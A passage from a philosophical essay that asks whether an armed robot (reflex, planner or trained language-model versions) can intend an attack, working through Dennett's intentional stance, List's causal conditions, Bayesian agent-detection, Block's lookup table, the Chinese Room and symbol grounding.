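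They also challenge Williams on commitment. People who have settled on a plan often keep a second one in reserve and choose their steps so that they can still switch. On this view, a model that is heading for one rhyme while another still influences the line might be doing something similar. But people use a fallback only if the first plan fails. If the soldier would set off for the southern ridge on three evenings out of ten, with no new information, she has not settled on the northern one. So Williams's worry about random choice still applies to the activations. However, C has another source of stability, because once it has written "northern ridge" in its plan, those words remain in its input and affect everything it computes afterwards. Only tests of the kind Friedman and Duede recommend could show whether those words keep C to the northern ridge.

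Those tests would not replace probes, which Friedman and Duede do not want to abandon. A robot that drives to the wrong ridge might have a confused goal, or it might have an accurate goal and a bad map. Arghal and colleagues could tell such cases apart only by looking inside the system.

On this evidence, B's plans already serve many of the functions that Bratman assigned to intentions, but only for matters that its engineers described in advance. C can plan for far more situations but sticks to its plans less reliably. The table compares all three versions on the six marks. It does not cover whether their inner states are really about trucks, or whose purposes they serve.

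| Mark | A (reflex) | B (planner) | C (trained model) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | A stored pattern for trucks, but nothing that represents the attack | A description of the required outcome | An order and a plan in words; probes of a comparable model found a rough map and the goal's position |
| Reasons | Absent: it fires at a truck that has already stopped | Present on Ward and colleagues' test | Probably present, but the test is sensitive to wording |
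| Guidance | Separate triggers, each with a fixed response | Present: it corrects the map and searches again | Present in behaviour; the link from inner plan to movement is only partly established |
| Commitment | Absent | Present if the program drops the goal only on proper grounds | The weakest mark: alternatives stay active, though a written plan may steady it |
| Planning | The crew did it | Present; the filter depends on the design | Present, and far more flexible than B's |
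| Self-knowledge | Absent | It can look up the goal behind each step | Occasional and unreliable |

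## Is it enough that a robot is best predicted as a rational agent?

Someone playing chess against a computer can predict its moves without studying its code. She assumes that it knows the rules and wants to win, then works out its best move. Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. On his view, a robot really does believe and want things if the stance works reliably on it in many different situations, so nobody has to check its inner workings against a list of criteria.

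### Three ways to predict a robot

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) compared three strategies for predicting what something will do. The physical stance applies the laws of physics to what the thing is made of. Someone could use it to predict where a robot will land after a shell throws it into the air. The design stance ignores the materials and assumes that the thing will do what its makers built it to do. Most people can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but their prediction can fail if extreme cold stops the clock from working as designed. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent.

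The design stance is enough to predict version A. Someone who has read its list of triggers knows that it will release its brakes at dusk and back up when its bumper hits a rock. The design stance also works for version B in principle, but the reader would have to carry out B's search by hand. It works badly for version C. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, an essay in memory of Dennett, explains why in the case of language models. Developers train the system until it finds a solution to a task, rather than writing the solution themselves. C's engineers know what they trained it to do, but they can predict little from that about how it will get past a rockfall.

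The intentional stance takes four steps. For B, halfway up the hill, they go as follows.

1. Assume that B is rational.
2. Work out what B ought to believe. Dennett's rule of thumb is to credit a system with every truth that matters to its interests and that its experience has put within reach. B's camera has pointed at the rockfall, so B believes that the north track is blocked. It has not seen the far side of the hill, so it has no belief about the mud there.
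3. Work out what B ought to want. For people, Dennett's list begins with things like survival, food and comfort. For B it begins with stopping the trucks.
4. Predict that B will do whatever best serves those wants if those beliefs are true.

The watcher predicts that B will go round to the far side and reach the ridge in time. She starts by assuming that B is perfectly rational and lowers her expectations if it acts less rationally than that. False beliefs need a special explanation. For example, if B fires at a wooden dummy with a stove inside, she will say that it correctly detected the heat and the outline but drew a false conclusion from them.

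These steps produce beliefs, desires and an action, but no separate intention. This matters in Bratman's case of two equally good ridges, because the watcher can't tell from B's beliefs and desires which one it will climb. But if she sees B survey the northern path and ignore the southern one, she will predict it better by adding that it has settled on the northern ridge. The stance therefore lets her ascribe intentions on the same condition as beliefs, that doing so improves her predictions.

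### Patterns that nobody invented

Dennett argued that treating something as a rational agent is more than pretending. Observers can choose whether to adopt this stance, but whether it works is an objective fact. He admitted that a lectern does exactly what a rational agent would do if it wanted to stay at the front of the lecture hall. But everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put, so the description adds no predictive power. Similarly, saying that an anti-personnel mine wants to kill whoever steps on it adds no predictions beyond those we can make from knowing that it explodes under pressure.

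The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested that people might need the stance only because they aren't good enough at physics to do without it. He imagined Martians who could predict every human movement from the motions of particles, and who would find people as simple as thermostats. Dennett replied that these Martians would still miss patterns in human behavior. They could predict how a stockbroker's fingers would move as he phoned in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements could have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Without the idea of ordering shares, the Martians would not see what all those movements had in common.

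In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett proposed that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a record of every data point, even if nobody has thought of that description yet. For example, a picture might have 900 dots, in ten rows of ninety, with ten black dots alternating with ten white ones. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but sending the rule takes far fewer. If some dots have the wrong colour, the sender can add a list of exceptions. Ten bits are enough to pick out any one of the 900 dots, so nine exceptions take about 90 bits. The rule saves less space as errors multiply, and it saves none when wrong dots are as common as right ones.

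His larger example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At every tick, a cell with exactly two of its eight neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three is on, and any other cell is off. In principle, one could arrange trillions of cells into a computer that plays chess against itself. An observer who knows only the rule can predict the next chess move by calculating the states of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks. If she also knows that the cells are playing chess, she can instead predict White's move by working out the best one. She will sometimes be wrong, because the program may play badly, but this method takes far less work.

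B's climb has the same structure. A full physical record would include every turn of its tracks and every voltage in its circuits. A map and the few words "It is trying to stop the trucks" give a person on the road most of what they would want to know.

On this view, two people can find different patterns in the same behaviour, and there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described the agent's real beliefs. Dennett accepted this. In his example, Brown and Jones each interpret a woman called Ella. Their predictions usually agree, and over the years they do about equally well, but Brown predicts that she will kill herself and Jones does not. Dennett held that even if she did kill herself, Jones might be entitled to treat the case as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. In the valley, one officer could likewise say that C intends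 to stop trucks, another could say that it intends to kill drivers, and neither need be mistaken. That is hard to accept about a killing, and it is a good reason to ask whether something inside the machine could determine what it intends.

### From a useful description to a cause

The philosopher Christian List thinks that Dennett's account makes agency depend too much on the observer. In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), he keeps Dennett's stance, but if explaining a system by its beliefs and goals works well, he takes this as evidence that the system really is an agent, not as what makes it one. The evidence is especially strong if nobody can do without that explanation. List compares this to the way physicists infer that gravity exists because it explains how things move.

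This raises the question of what the evidence is evidence for. Part of List's answer is that an agent's mental states cause its actions. He counts a state as the cause of an action if two conditions hold:

1. If the agent had not been in that state, it would not have performed the action.
2. If the agent had been in that state in other, similar circumstances, it would have performed the action there too.

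Engineers could check both conditions on B. The state is the stored goal that no truck gets past the bend, and the action is firing at the first truck. They delete the goal but leave the camera, map and gun unchanged. B stays where it is and doesn't fire, so the first condition holds. They then restore the goal and, an hour later, send a truck of another colour past a different ridge. B fires again, so the second condition holds.

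The goal explains the shot better than the exact pattern of electric charge in B's memory does, even though the goal consists of those charges on this occasion. If the program had stored the same goal at another address, that pattern would have been absent and B would still have fired, so the pattern fails the first condition. Dennett had made a similar point in a footnote about a restaurant sign that reads "Free Lunch". The sign draws bigger crowds in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by affects the crowd more than changing its colour does.

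However, A also meets the two conditions. If its crew erase the stored outline of a truck, it does not fire, and if they restore the outline, it fires at trucks in many circumstances. Yet the outline is not a goal, so the conditions can show that a state caused the shot but not that the state was an intention. To show that it was an intention, List also requires that treating the system as an agent explains it clearly better than any alternative.

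B may not meet that requirement. List denies that a chess computer meets it, because the computer can be described as a mechanism that maps each board position to a next position. B is similar, since it also searches for the best-ranked sequence of moves. But List adds in a footnote that if the rule for getting from one position to the next has to mention the program's objective, the description may still include the goal. This seems to apply to B, because anyone describing its behaviour without mentioning the trucks would need a separate entry for every possible map.

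List is more willing to count a system as an agent when it is so complex that nobody can explain it in any other way, which would favour counting C as one. One of his examples is a military drone that guards a coastline for long periods and responds flexibly to threats that nobody defined in advance. But complexity can't be enough by itself. A storm is too complex to calculate in detail, yet forecasters don't predict it by attributing goals to it. The evidence for agency is that the intentional stance succeeds where other methods fail, and C's engineers would have to show that it does, not just that they can't explain C in another way.

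### Calculating the odds that something is an agent

Both philosophers rely on judgements about which description works better. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned that comparison into a calculation. They describe a system in two ways. A device reacts to its inputs according to fixed tendencies. An agent has a goal and mostly chooses the best action for reaching it. Starting from even odds, they use Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

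P(agent | behaviour) = *M*(agent) / [*M*(agent) + *M*(device)]

Here *M*(agent) is the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is an agent, averaged over the goals it might have. *M*(device) is the same average over possible devices.

Suppose a watcher sees a robot make ten moves on a grid. It starts facing north, goes north four times, meets a rockfall, goes east twice and then north four times to the ridge. The ground is so steep that any other route would have been slower.

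If the robot is an agent, the watcher considers two possible goals, the ridge and a ford to the south, and gives each a weight of one half. A robot bound for the ridge with error rate ε makes ten correct moves with probability (1 − ε)¹⁰. The watcher doesn't know ε, so she averages this probability over all values of ε from 0 to 1 and gets 1/11. The ford contributes almost nothing, because the robot went the wrong way to reach it. So *M*(agent) is about ½ × 1/11 = 1/22.

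If the robot is a device, its move depends only on what is in front of it and on its last move. The watcher doesn't know its tendencies, so she gives each of the four directions a probability of 1/4 the first time it meets a situation. If it keeps reacting the same way to that situation, her probability for that reaction rises to 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and so on. Multiplying the probabilities gives the following results.

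| Situation | What the robot did | Probability for a device |
|---|---|---|
| Clear ahead, last move north | North, seven times | 1/120 |
| Blocked ahead, last move north | East, once | 1/4 |
| Clear ahead, last move east | East once, then north once | 1/20 |
| All ten moves | | 1/9,600 |

The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore (1/22) / (1/22 + 1/9,600), or about 99.8%.

Orseau and colleagues ran calculations of this kind on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. When it went straight to one balloon, the odds were more than 900 to 1 that it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away. When it ran in circles, or turned whenever it met a wall, the device description was much more probable. The rule "turn right at a wall" predicted its path better than the goal of avoiding walls did. Random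 movement suited neither description, but the device description was still more probable, at 92%.

The result depends on which devices the watcher has thought of. Suppose she knows that some crews, like version A's, load a route in advance, and gives a tenth of the weight on devices to a machine that replays the quickest route to the ridge. That machine makes all ten moves with certainty, so *M*(device) rises to just over 1/10. The probability that the robot is an agent falls from 99.8% to about 31%, although its moves are the same. Orseau and colleagues deliberately left out the design stance, which provides explanations such as a stored route. The watcher should separate the two explanations by changing the world rather than watching for longer. If she rolls a boulder onto the track, a robot that replays its route will drive into it, while B will find another way.

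### The thermostat

A thermostat turns the heating on when the room is too cold and off when it is warm enough. One can say that it wants the room to be at 20 degrees and believes that it is at 18. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the border of agency, because describing it as an agent is about as simple as describing it as a mechanism. List denies that it is an agent of the relevant kind, since the mechanical explanation works perfectly well.

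Dennett counted the thermostat as a believer, but as the poorest possible case. Its "belief" is hardly about heat, because the same mechanism, connected to different equipment, could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. He then imagined improving it step by step, so that it could see people shivering, hear complaints, know enough geography to expect cold in Winnipeg in December, and buy its own fuel. Each addition makes the machine harder to connect to a different job without rebuilding it, and makes its states more definitely about the temperature of this room. Dennett saw no point in this process at which real belief begins. On this view, A, B and C differ in degree from both the thermostat and the soldier.

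*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues more cautiously that even if sceptics are right that thermostats lack something essential, a theory should explain in what sense they behave as though they were agents. That is a reasonable aim for engineers, but such a theory leaves open whether B intends to attack or only behaves as though it does.

### The machine that looks up every reply

The American philosopher Ned Block offered a harder case in "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981). He imagined programmers who write down every sensible conversation of a certain length. Their machine finds the conversation that matches what the other person has said so far and reads out the next line. It would talk as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster.

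An armed version would store a movement for every possible series of camera images. It would climb the ridge, get round rockfalls and hold its fire if the trucks had already broken down. A watcher who took the intentional stance would predict its behaviour as well as she predicts the soldier's, and no behavioural test could show that it was only looking up stored movements.

Nobody could build a robot that runs on such a table. If its camera could distinguish only ten situations a second, a table for one minute would need 10⁶⁰ entries, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. Dennett's defenders can reply with his argument that the need to produce varied behaviour severely limits how a system can work inside, because any clumsy design soon becomes impossibly large. In practice, then, a robot that passes every test must contain something much more compact than a table. Block answered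 that he was discussing what intelligence is, and that a merely conceivable machine is enough for that purpose.

List's conditions distinguish the table from B better than the stance alone does. The table has an entry that makes the robot fire after one particular series of images. Without that entry the robot would not have fired, so the first condition holds. But in slightly different circumstances it would have used another entry, so the second condition fails. B's stored goal produces the right action across many situations, and no state in the table does this. List therefore has a reason to deny that the table intends anything, without appealing to consciousness or to what the machine is made of.

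The comparison should not count against every machine that merely reacts. Orseau and colleagues mention a network from AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, that plays well without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is short. Unlike a lookup table, the network has to respond well to positions that nobody entered.

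### The blue-minimizing robot

Scott Alexander's essay *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* (2011) describes an armed machine much closer to A. It drives forward, sweeps its camera around and fires a laser at anything that looks blue enough. Someone watching would conclude that its goal is to rid the world of blue things, perhaps because its makers are fighting people in blue uniforms.

Then somebody puts the robot in a room where a grey projector casts a blue hologram. The robot ignores the projector and keeps shooting at the hologram, which has no effect. Next, somebody fits its camera with a lens that makes yellow things look blue. The robot doesn't resist, and afterwards it shoots at yellow things. Alexander also gives it a separate module with human-level intelligence that understands holograms and lenses perfectly, but this makes no difference because nothing connects the module to the laser.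 He concludes that the goal belonged to the robot's makers, and that the robot itself has no goal and merely carries out a program.

The mistakes alone do not prove this. A soldier might also shoot at a hologram of a truck, or at the wrong vehicles if someone had tampered with her goggles, and she would still be trying to stop trucks. The difference is that once she found out, she would look for the projector or take off the goggles, whereas the robot goes on as before. Whether B would do better depends on its program. If it compares the camera with a second sensor and corrects its map when they disagree, it can recover from the errors the lens causes. If the camera is its only source of information, it will shoot at whatever the camera labels a truck, and an observer would need other evidence to tell whether it has a false belief or lacks a goal.

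In the discussion below the essay, Wei Dai described another robot that would behave exactly like Alexander's. This one models the world as a grid of coloured cells, predicts that shooting a blue cell will change its colour, and ranks worlds with fewer blue cells higher. It does choose actions for their expected results, but its model leaves out holograms and lenses. No test of behaviour could tell the two robots apart. An engineer could do so by reversing the ranking and seeing whether the shooting stopped, which is another use of List's first condition.

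### Can anyone measure a goal objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. They mainly criticize a measure by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, which treats a system as directed at a goal to the extent that we can predict its choices by assuming it pursues that goal as effectively as possible. The standard illustration is a mouse looking for cheese in a maze.

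One objection is that the same behavior can fit many goals equally well. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat, and these goals could be divided ever more finely. Another objection is that behavior doesn't reveal a goal when nothing the agent does can affect whether it is achieved. In a maze without cheese, every move is equally good, so a mouse that is searching for cheese looks the same as one that is wandering. Similarly, a robot beside a road that trucks no longer use would look the same whether it was waiting to attack one or just parked.

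The example also includes a second mouse. If one mouse moves away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell, and that depends on what each expects the other to do. The calculation soon becomes too large to carry out. This objection is especially relevant to war, where a robot that retreats from the road may be giving up or setting a trap.

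Rajcic and Søgaard argue that looking inside a system does not help to detect goals, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different internal means. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not a property of the system. They would rather put machines in realistic simulations and observe their behavior.

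The experiment shows only that one method could not recover two artificial tasks from the weights of very simple networks. The maze study did recover the rough position of a goal from a language model's activations. The objection about detail also applies to people, but further observation can narrow down what the soldier wants, as it does when the driver runs. The worked example supports part of the criticism, since adding one more kind of device changed the answer from 99.8% to 31%. But once the watcher has chosen her descriptions, the number depends on the robot's moves rather than her wishes, and new observations can show that she chose badly.

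Defenders of measurement have several replies. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves accept the most modest one, that such scores can be useful tools even if goals are elusive in theory, as long as researchers state their assumptions. A method by Tom Everitt and colleagues deals with some of the odd cases by first measuring what a system can do and then how far it uses that ability for the task. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, combine the intentional stance with evidence from inside the network and test their method in more complex settings than Orseau's small grids. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes interventions to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with a mechanism that stores a goal and keeps it stable. This approach looks the most promising for the armed robot because it would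 separate B from both the look-up table and Alexander's robot.

### What the robot and the soldier would share

If Dennett was right, "The robot intends to attack" can be literally true in the ordinary sense of "intends". It is true of B for the same reason it is true of the soldier, which is that the interpretation that best predicts what each of them does includes that intention. A reader of *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* objected that people use one intentional stance for thermostats and another for humans. Anyone who hears that the soldier wants to reach the ridge also expects her to get tired and to fear the guns across the valley, and nobody expects this of B. But people also expect different things of a general and a frightened recruit who both intend to attack, without using the word in two senses. The extra expectations seem to come from what people know about each of them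 rather than from the meaning of "intends".

Even if the stance predicts both the soldier and the robot well, that does not show that they have the same kind of inner state. Dennett thought it plausible that people have something like sentences in their heads that correspond to their beliefs, but he treated this as a separate hypothesis that the success of the stance does not prove. List's version also requires that some state of the robot make the difference to what it does. B's goal and the soldier's intention could both meet that requirement, and so have similar functional roles, but still differ in what they are made of, where their content came from and whether having them feels like anything.

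Being best predicted as a rational agent also does not make a robot an appropriate target for blame. List argues that a system could choose and control its actions without being conscious, but that moral responsibility also requires the ability to think in moral terms. He thinks that great apes probably choose and control their actions, but that non-human animals largely lack the ability to think in moral terms.

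## Do sensors, motors and action give a robot's inner states meaning?

The robot's body might make version B's symbol stand for trucks, even if the label TRUCK doesn't. B's camera responds to trucks and its gun can hit them, whereas a chess program on a desk has no such connections to the world. Philosophers have argued about whether these connections give a machine's inner states their meaning since 1980, when John Searle published the Chinese Room, a thought experiment against the idea that running a program can produce understanding. One of the objections he discussed involved robots.

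### A man who answers questions in Chinese

Searle aimed his argument at programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Readers can tell that he didn't eat it, although no sentence in the story states this. Schank's programs could also answer questions about unstated details like this, because they contained a general description of what happens in restaurants. Some researchers concluded that the programs literally understood the stories.

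In "Minds, Brains, and Programs", which MIT's *John R. Searle, “Minds, brains, and programs”* (2015) excerpts at length, Searle imagined doing the computer's work himself. He is locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with English rules for matching the symbols by shape and handing other symbols back. Without his knowledge, they call the batches a script, a story and questions, and they call the symbols he hands back answers. He gets so good at following the rules that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and not a word of the Chinese ones.

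The core of the argument, adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument*, is short:

1. If running the right program is enough for understanding Chinese, then anything that runs it understands Chinese.
2. Searle could run the program without understanding Chinese.
3. So running the right program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Searle later put the point more generally, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains. Programs are purely formal, meaning they operate on symbols by shape alone, while minds have contents. Rules about shapes (syntax) are not enough to produce contents (semantics), so no program is enough for a mind. The Chinese room mainly serves to make the premise about syntax believable.

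The same man could run B's search by hand. He would look up which actions require which conditions, reject sequences that let X17 go past X4, and hand out a plan for climbing a ridge without knowing that there was a ridge. He could also run version C, though the arithmetic would take him several lifetimes. Searle thought that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, and he allowed that an artificial machine might think too if it had the relevant causal powers of a brain. He denied only that a program could be enough by itself.

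Many critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and the data and work outdoors. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. This answer is not decisive, because, as the philosopher Jack Copeland pointed out, something inside the man's head might understand Chinese even though he does not, just as catching a ball involves parts of the brain solving equations that the catcher has never learned. But anyone who credits the system with understanding still has to explain why its symbols are about hamburgers rather than something else or nothing.

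### The robot reply

According to the robot reply, symbols need a body to have meaning. Suppose someone puts the computer inside a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, and the computer makes it walk about, hammer nails and do something very much like seeing. Supporters of this reply agree with Searle that the computer in the closed room understands nothing, but they think the robot would understand, because its symbols would be connected to the things they stand for.

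The reply relies on causal theories of reference, on which a word refers to a thing because of a causal connection between the thing and people's use of the word. *John Searle's Chinese Room Argument* (Anderson, 2005) illustrates the idea with pigs. A desktop computer might produce a fine lecture on pigs, but if someone put a pig on its keyboard, the computer would know nothing about it. But when a robot picks out the pigs in a farmyard, light from a pig reaches its camera, the camera sends signals to the computer, and the computer produces the words "I see a pig".

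Philosophers had reasons for such theories that were unrelated to robots. Hilary Putnam imagined a brain in a vat, with a computer feeding it a simulated world. He argued that its thoughts might sound like English, but its word "vat" would not refer to vats, because its senses had never connected it to any. Saul Kripke argued that people can refer to someone about whom they know almost nothing, because their use of a name goes back through other speakers to an original naming. A person's words can therefore be connected to things directly, through the senses, or indirectly, through other people. The soldier in the valley has both kinds of connection: she has seen many trucks, and she can also intend to cut off a garrison commander whom she knows only from her sergeant's briefing.

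On a causal theory, a symbol's meaning depends on its connections rather than its label. Suppose B's engineers keep the label TRUCK but connect the symbol to a sheep detector. B will now wait on the ridge for sheep and fire at them. The symbol will then stand for sheep, either immediately or after a period of such use.

### Searle inside the robot

Searle answered by moving the room into the robot. He doesn't know that some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, or that some of those he hands out drive the motors in the robot's arms and legs. Anderson describes what the man would receive if the camera pointed at a pig: a line of zeros, two more lines of zeros, then a line with some ones in the middle where the outline begins. To him, these look no different from the digits that encode a typed question. In the excerpts from MIT, Searle calls himself "the robot's homunculus",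 the little man in its head, but one who doesn't know what is going on. He concluded that the robot has no intentional states and moves only because of its wiring and its program.

Searle added that people who make the robot reply give up the view that a program is enough by itself, since they add causal relations with the world to the program. That is true, but it matters only to someone who holds that view. All three versions of the armed robot have sensors and a gun, so a defender of their intentions can accept Searle's original conclusion and still argue that their bodies give their inner states meaning.

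Searle's main answer assumes that if the man doesn't know what the digits are about, they are about nothing, at least as far as the robot is concerned. But a clerk in a wartime signals office can relay a coded report of a troop train without knowing the code, and the report is still about the train. Searle could reply that this is only because the people at each end of the line understand it, whereas nobody in the robot understands anything. So the example doesn't refute him, but it does show that the ignorance of whoever carries out the steps isn't enough to prove that the digits are about nothing. The remaining dispute is whether a state can be about something when nobody is aware of what it is about. Searle thought it couldn't, because he tied meaning to consciousness, while most causal theorists think it can.

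### Fodor, Boden, Rey and Crane

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several critics who defended the robot in different ways. One was Jerry Fodor, who had helped to develop the theory that thinking is computation. In 1980 he accepted that running the same program as a brain is not enough for having beliefs, but he held that a robot could have them if it had the right causal connections to the world. He objected that Searle had found one connection that fails, a man sitting in the robot's head, and inferred that all of them do. By 1991 Fodor argued instead that the man is not running the program at all, because a symbol must cause its effect directly, with nobody in between. Searle called this perhaps the most desperate of the "zillions" of criticisms he had received.

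Fodor's earlier reply is better, although he admitted that nobody knew what the right connections were. It is also unclear why the man's presence would be a problem. As long as he follows the rules, a truck on the road produces one series of digits, an empty road produces another, and the gun moves accordingly. If this dependence on what is on the road gives the robot's symbols their meaning, a causal theorist could accept that Searle's man is inside the robot and still say that its symbols are about trucks.

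Margaret Boden rejected the premise that programs are purely formal. In 1988 she argued that running a program makes things happen, and that these effects give any program "a toehold in semantics". When B runs an instruction to search again, it starts another search, so in a sense the instruction means something to the machine. But this connects the instruction only to the machine's own operations, not yet to trucks. Boden's other objection is more useful for the armed robot. She argued that people need brains to see things and understand English, but that it is the person who sees and understands, not the brain. The man inside the robot does the job of its brain, so he is the wrong place to look for understanding.

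Georges Rey combined the robot reply with the reply that the whole system understands. In 2002 he described what he called a modest mind, which perceives, draws inferences, makes decisions based on its goals and its representations of the world, and translates between those representations and a natural language. Rey argued that explaining its behaviour would require the same beliefs and desires as explaining a Chinese speaker's. He also cared about how a system produces its behaviour, so Ned Block's machine that looks up every reply would not qualify. B has a narrow form of everything on Rey's list except language, and C at least appears to have all of it.

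In 1991 Tim Crane suggested that if Searle memorised the rules, left the Chinese room and started acting among Chinese people, he would before long realise what the symbols meant. Crane accepted that thinking could not then be symbol manipulation alone. However, Searle would already recognise shops and food and would only have to attach new symbols to them, so the example doesn't explain how a robot's first symbols could acquire a meaning.

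### Who wrecks the city?

The encyclopedia also describes a case closer to an attack, in which a giant robot smashes much of Tokyo while Searle sits inside it, following the program in his notebooks and unaware of the destruction. He is not guilty of homicide, because he is not the agent who commits the acts. Anscombe's test gives the same result. If a survivor asked him why he had knocked down a tower, he would say he didn't know he was doing that. He was acting intentionally under the description "looking up the next rule".

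If Searle is not the agent, it does not follow that the robot is. The programmers might have listed the buildings in advance, in which case they planned the attack much as version A's crew planned the ambush. Or they might have written a program for moving freight that went wrong, and the destruction might be no more intentional than an earthquake. To rule out an accident, an investigator would need to know whether the robot's movements were aimed at the buildings, including whether it would have gone round a canal to reach the next tower and whether the states that steered it stood for towers. What Searle knows or doesn't know in his room does not help to answer either question. The case is a good objection to using his ignorance as a test, but it does not establish that the robot intended anything.

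### Harnad's dictionary

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who defended Searle against the reply that the whole system understands, turned the dispute into a design problem. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could belong to the system itself instead of depending on the people who interpret them. He compared a purely symbolic program to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each definition leads to more Chinese words and never to the things they stand for.

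Harnad proposed building meaning up from the senses. An iconic representation is an analogue copy of the pattern that an object casts on the sensors. A categorical representation is a feature detector, inborn or learned, that picks out what the members of a category have in common. A symbol is grounded, or connected to the world, when it is the name of such a category. Other symbols can then get their meaning from combinations of grounded ones. In his example, a system with grounded symbols for "horse" and "stripes" can learn from a description what a zebra is and recognise the first one it meets.

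Engineers could ground B's symbols in this way. From camera images, a detector learns what trucks have in common across distances, angles and lighting, and the symbol TRUCK names whatever the detector picks out. If B also has a grounded symbol for a cylindrical tank, its engineers can define a fuel truck in words, and B can spot one without having received a picture of it. The man in the robot would still see only digits, but the rules he followed would now depend on the shapes of things on the road as well as on the arbitrary shapes of symbols.

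Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that Harnad's solution is incomplete because it ties symbols to sensory representations without explaining what makes the sensory representations represent the world. An image might represent a truck by resembling it, but the theory would then need an account of how resemblance makes one thing represent another. They distinguish five relations that researchers call grounding, including the common ground between people in a conversation and the link between a sentence and a database. Only referential grounding, the connection between a representation and the thing it stands for, answers Harnad's question.

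### How a state can be wrong about a truck

A causal connection is not enough to give an inner state meaning, because it leaves no room for mistakes. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, illustrate this with a frog. Flies trigger a certain state in its nervous system, but bees occasionally do too. If the state is about whatever causes it, it is about flies or bees, and it is correct in both cases. The same problem arises when B fires at a wooden dummy with a stove inside. If TRUCK stands for whatever triggers it, it stands for trucks or heated dummies, and B made no mistake.

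Most current theories solve this by asking what a state is for. A heart pumps blood and also makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because hearts exist today thanks to the pumping of earlier hearts. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same idea to representations and require two things:

1. The state carries information about something in the world, as smoke carries information about fire.
2. Evolution, learning or training preserved the state because it carried that information and the system could use it.

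If training preserved B's detector because it responded to trucks, then its function is to respond to trucks. When it responds to the dummy, it fails at that function, so B has made a mistake about what is on the road.

Suppose engineers fill a new network with random numbers that all happen to match C's. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the duplicate's states would be about nothing, because no training had selected them, although a little further training would soon begin to change that. In the same body, the duplicate would take the same order, climb the same ridge and fire at the same truck as C. Yet on this theory, C might intend to attack and the duplicate could not, and examining the two robots as they are now would not reveal the difference. Anyone who identifies mental states by their functional role will see this strange consequence as a reason to reject the theory. It may also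 be a reason to treat history as one good source of correctness conditions, but not the only possible one.

### What a network can learn about trucks from text

C acquired much of its information about trucks from text. In 2020, Emily Bender and Alexander Koller used a thought experiment about a superintelligent octopus to argue that text alone can't provide meaning. Two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. The octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, then cuts the cable and answers both people itself. It has never matched a signal to an actual coconut or tree. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's version, the octopus replies so well that the castaways may never notice, yet its replies still seem to have no meaning apart from the castaways' interpretation.

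Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem, since language models calculate with lists of numbers (vectors) instead of the discrete symbols that concerned Harnad. They think the models can solve it. The condition about information is fairly easy to meet, because the people who wrote the training text interacted with the world and their writing carries traces of it. People rely on such indirect connections too. Most can talk about enriched uranium, for example, though they have never been near it.

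Selection is harder, because a model's basic training rewards it for predicting the next piece of text, and success at that depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore appeal mainly to later training. In their simplest example, people read pairs of answers and choose the more truthful one, and developers adjust the network to make such answers more likely. Whether an answer is true depends on the world, so this training preserves inner states that help the model keep track of the world. The states can have this function even if the model gets some facts wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that predicting text is sometimes enough. One model that learned Othello from lists of moves formed an internal representation of the board. When researchers altered one square in that representation, the moves the model predicted changed to suit the altered board.

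Not everyone accepts this. Florin Cojocariu, in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, maintains that the problem remains unsolved. In a comment on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wolfgang Stegemann objects that all the meaning comes from the people who write the texts, set the targets and interpret the results. He adds that a thermometer's reading changes with the temperature although the thermometer understands nothing. Another commenter, Wojciech Kryszak, points out that engineers also tune the simple controllers in ordinary machinery until they work, and asks what the difference is.

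The thermometer is a weak objection because Coelho Mollo and Millière explicitly don't claim that their models understand anything. They attribute something more basic to them, which they also find in cells of the visual cortex that respond to edges. Kryszak's question is harder, because Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory probably implies that some tuned controllers have very simple representations too. That seems tolerable if representing something requires little, but the less it requires, the less having representations helps to show that a robot intends an attack.

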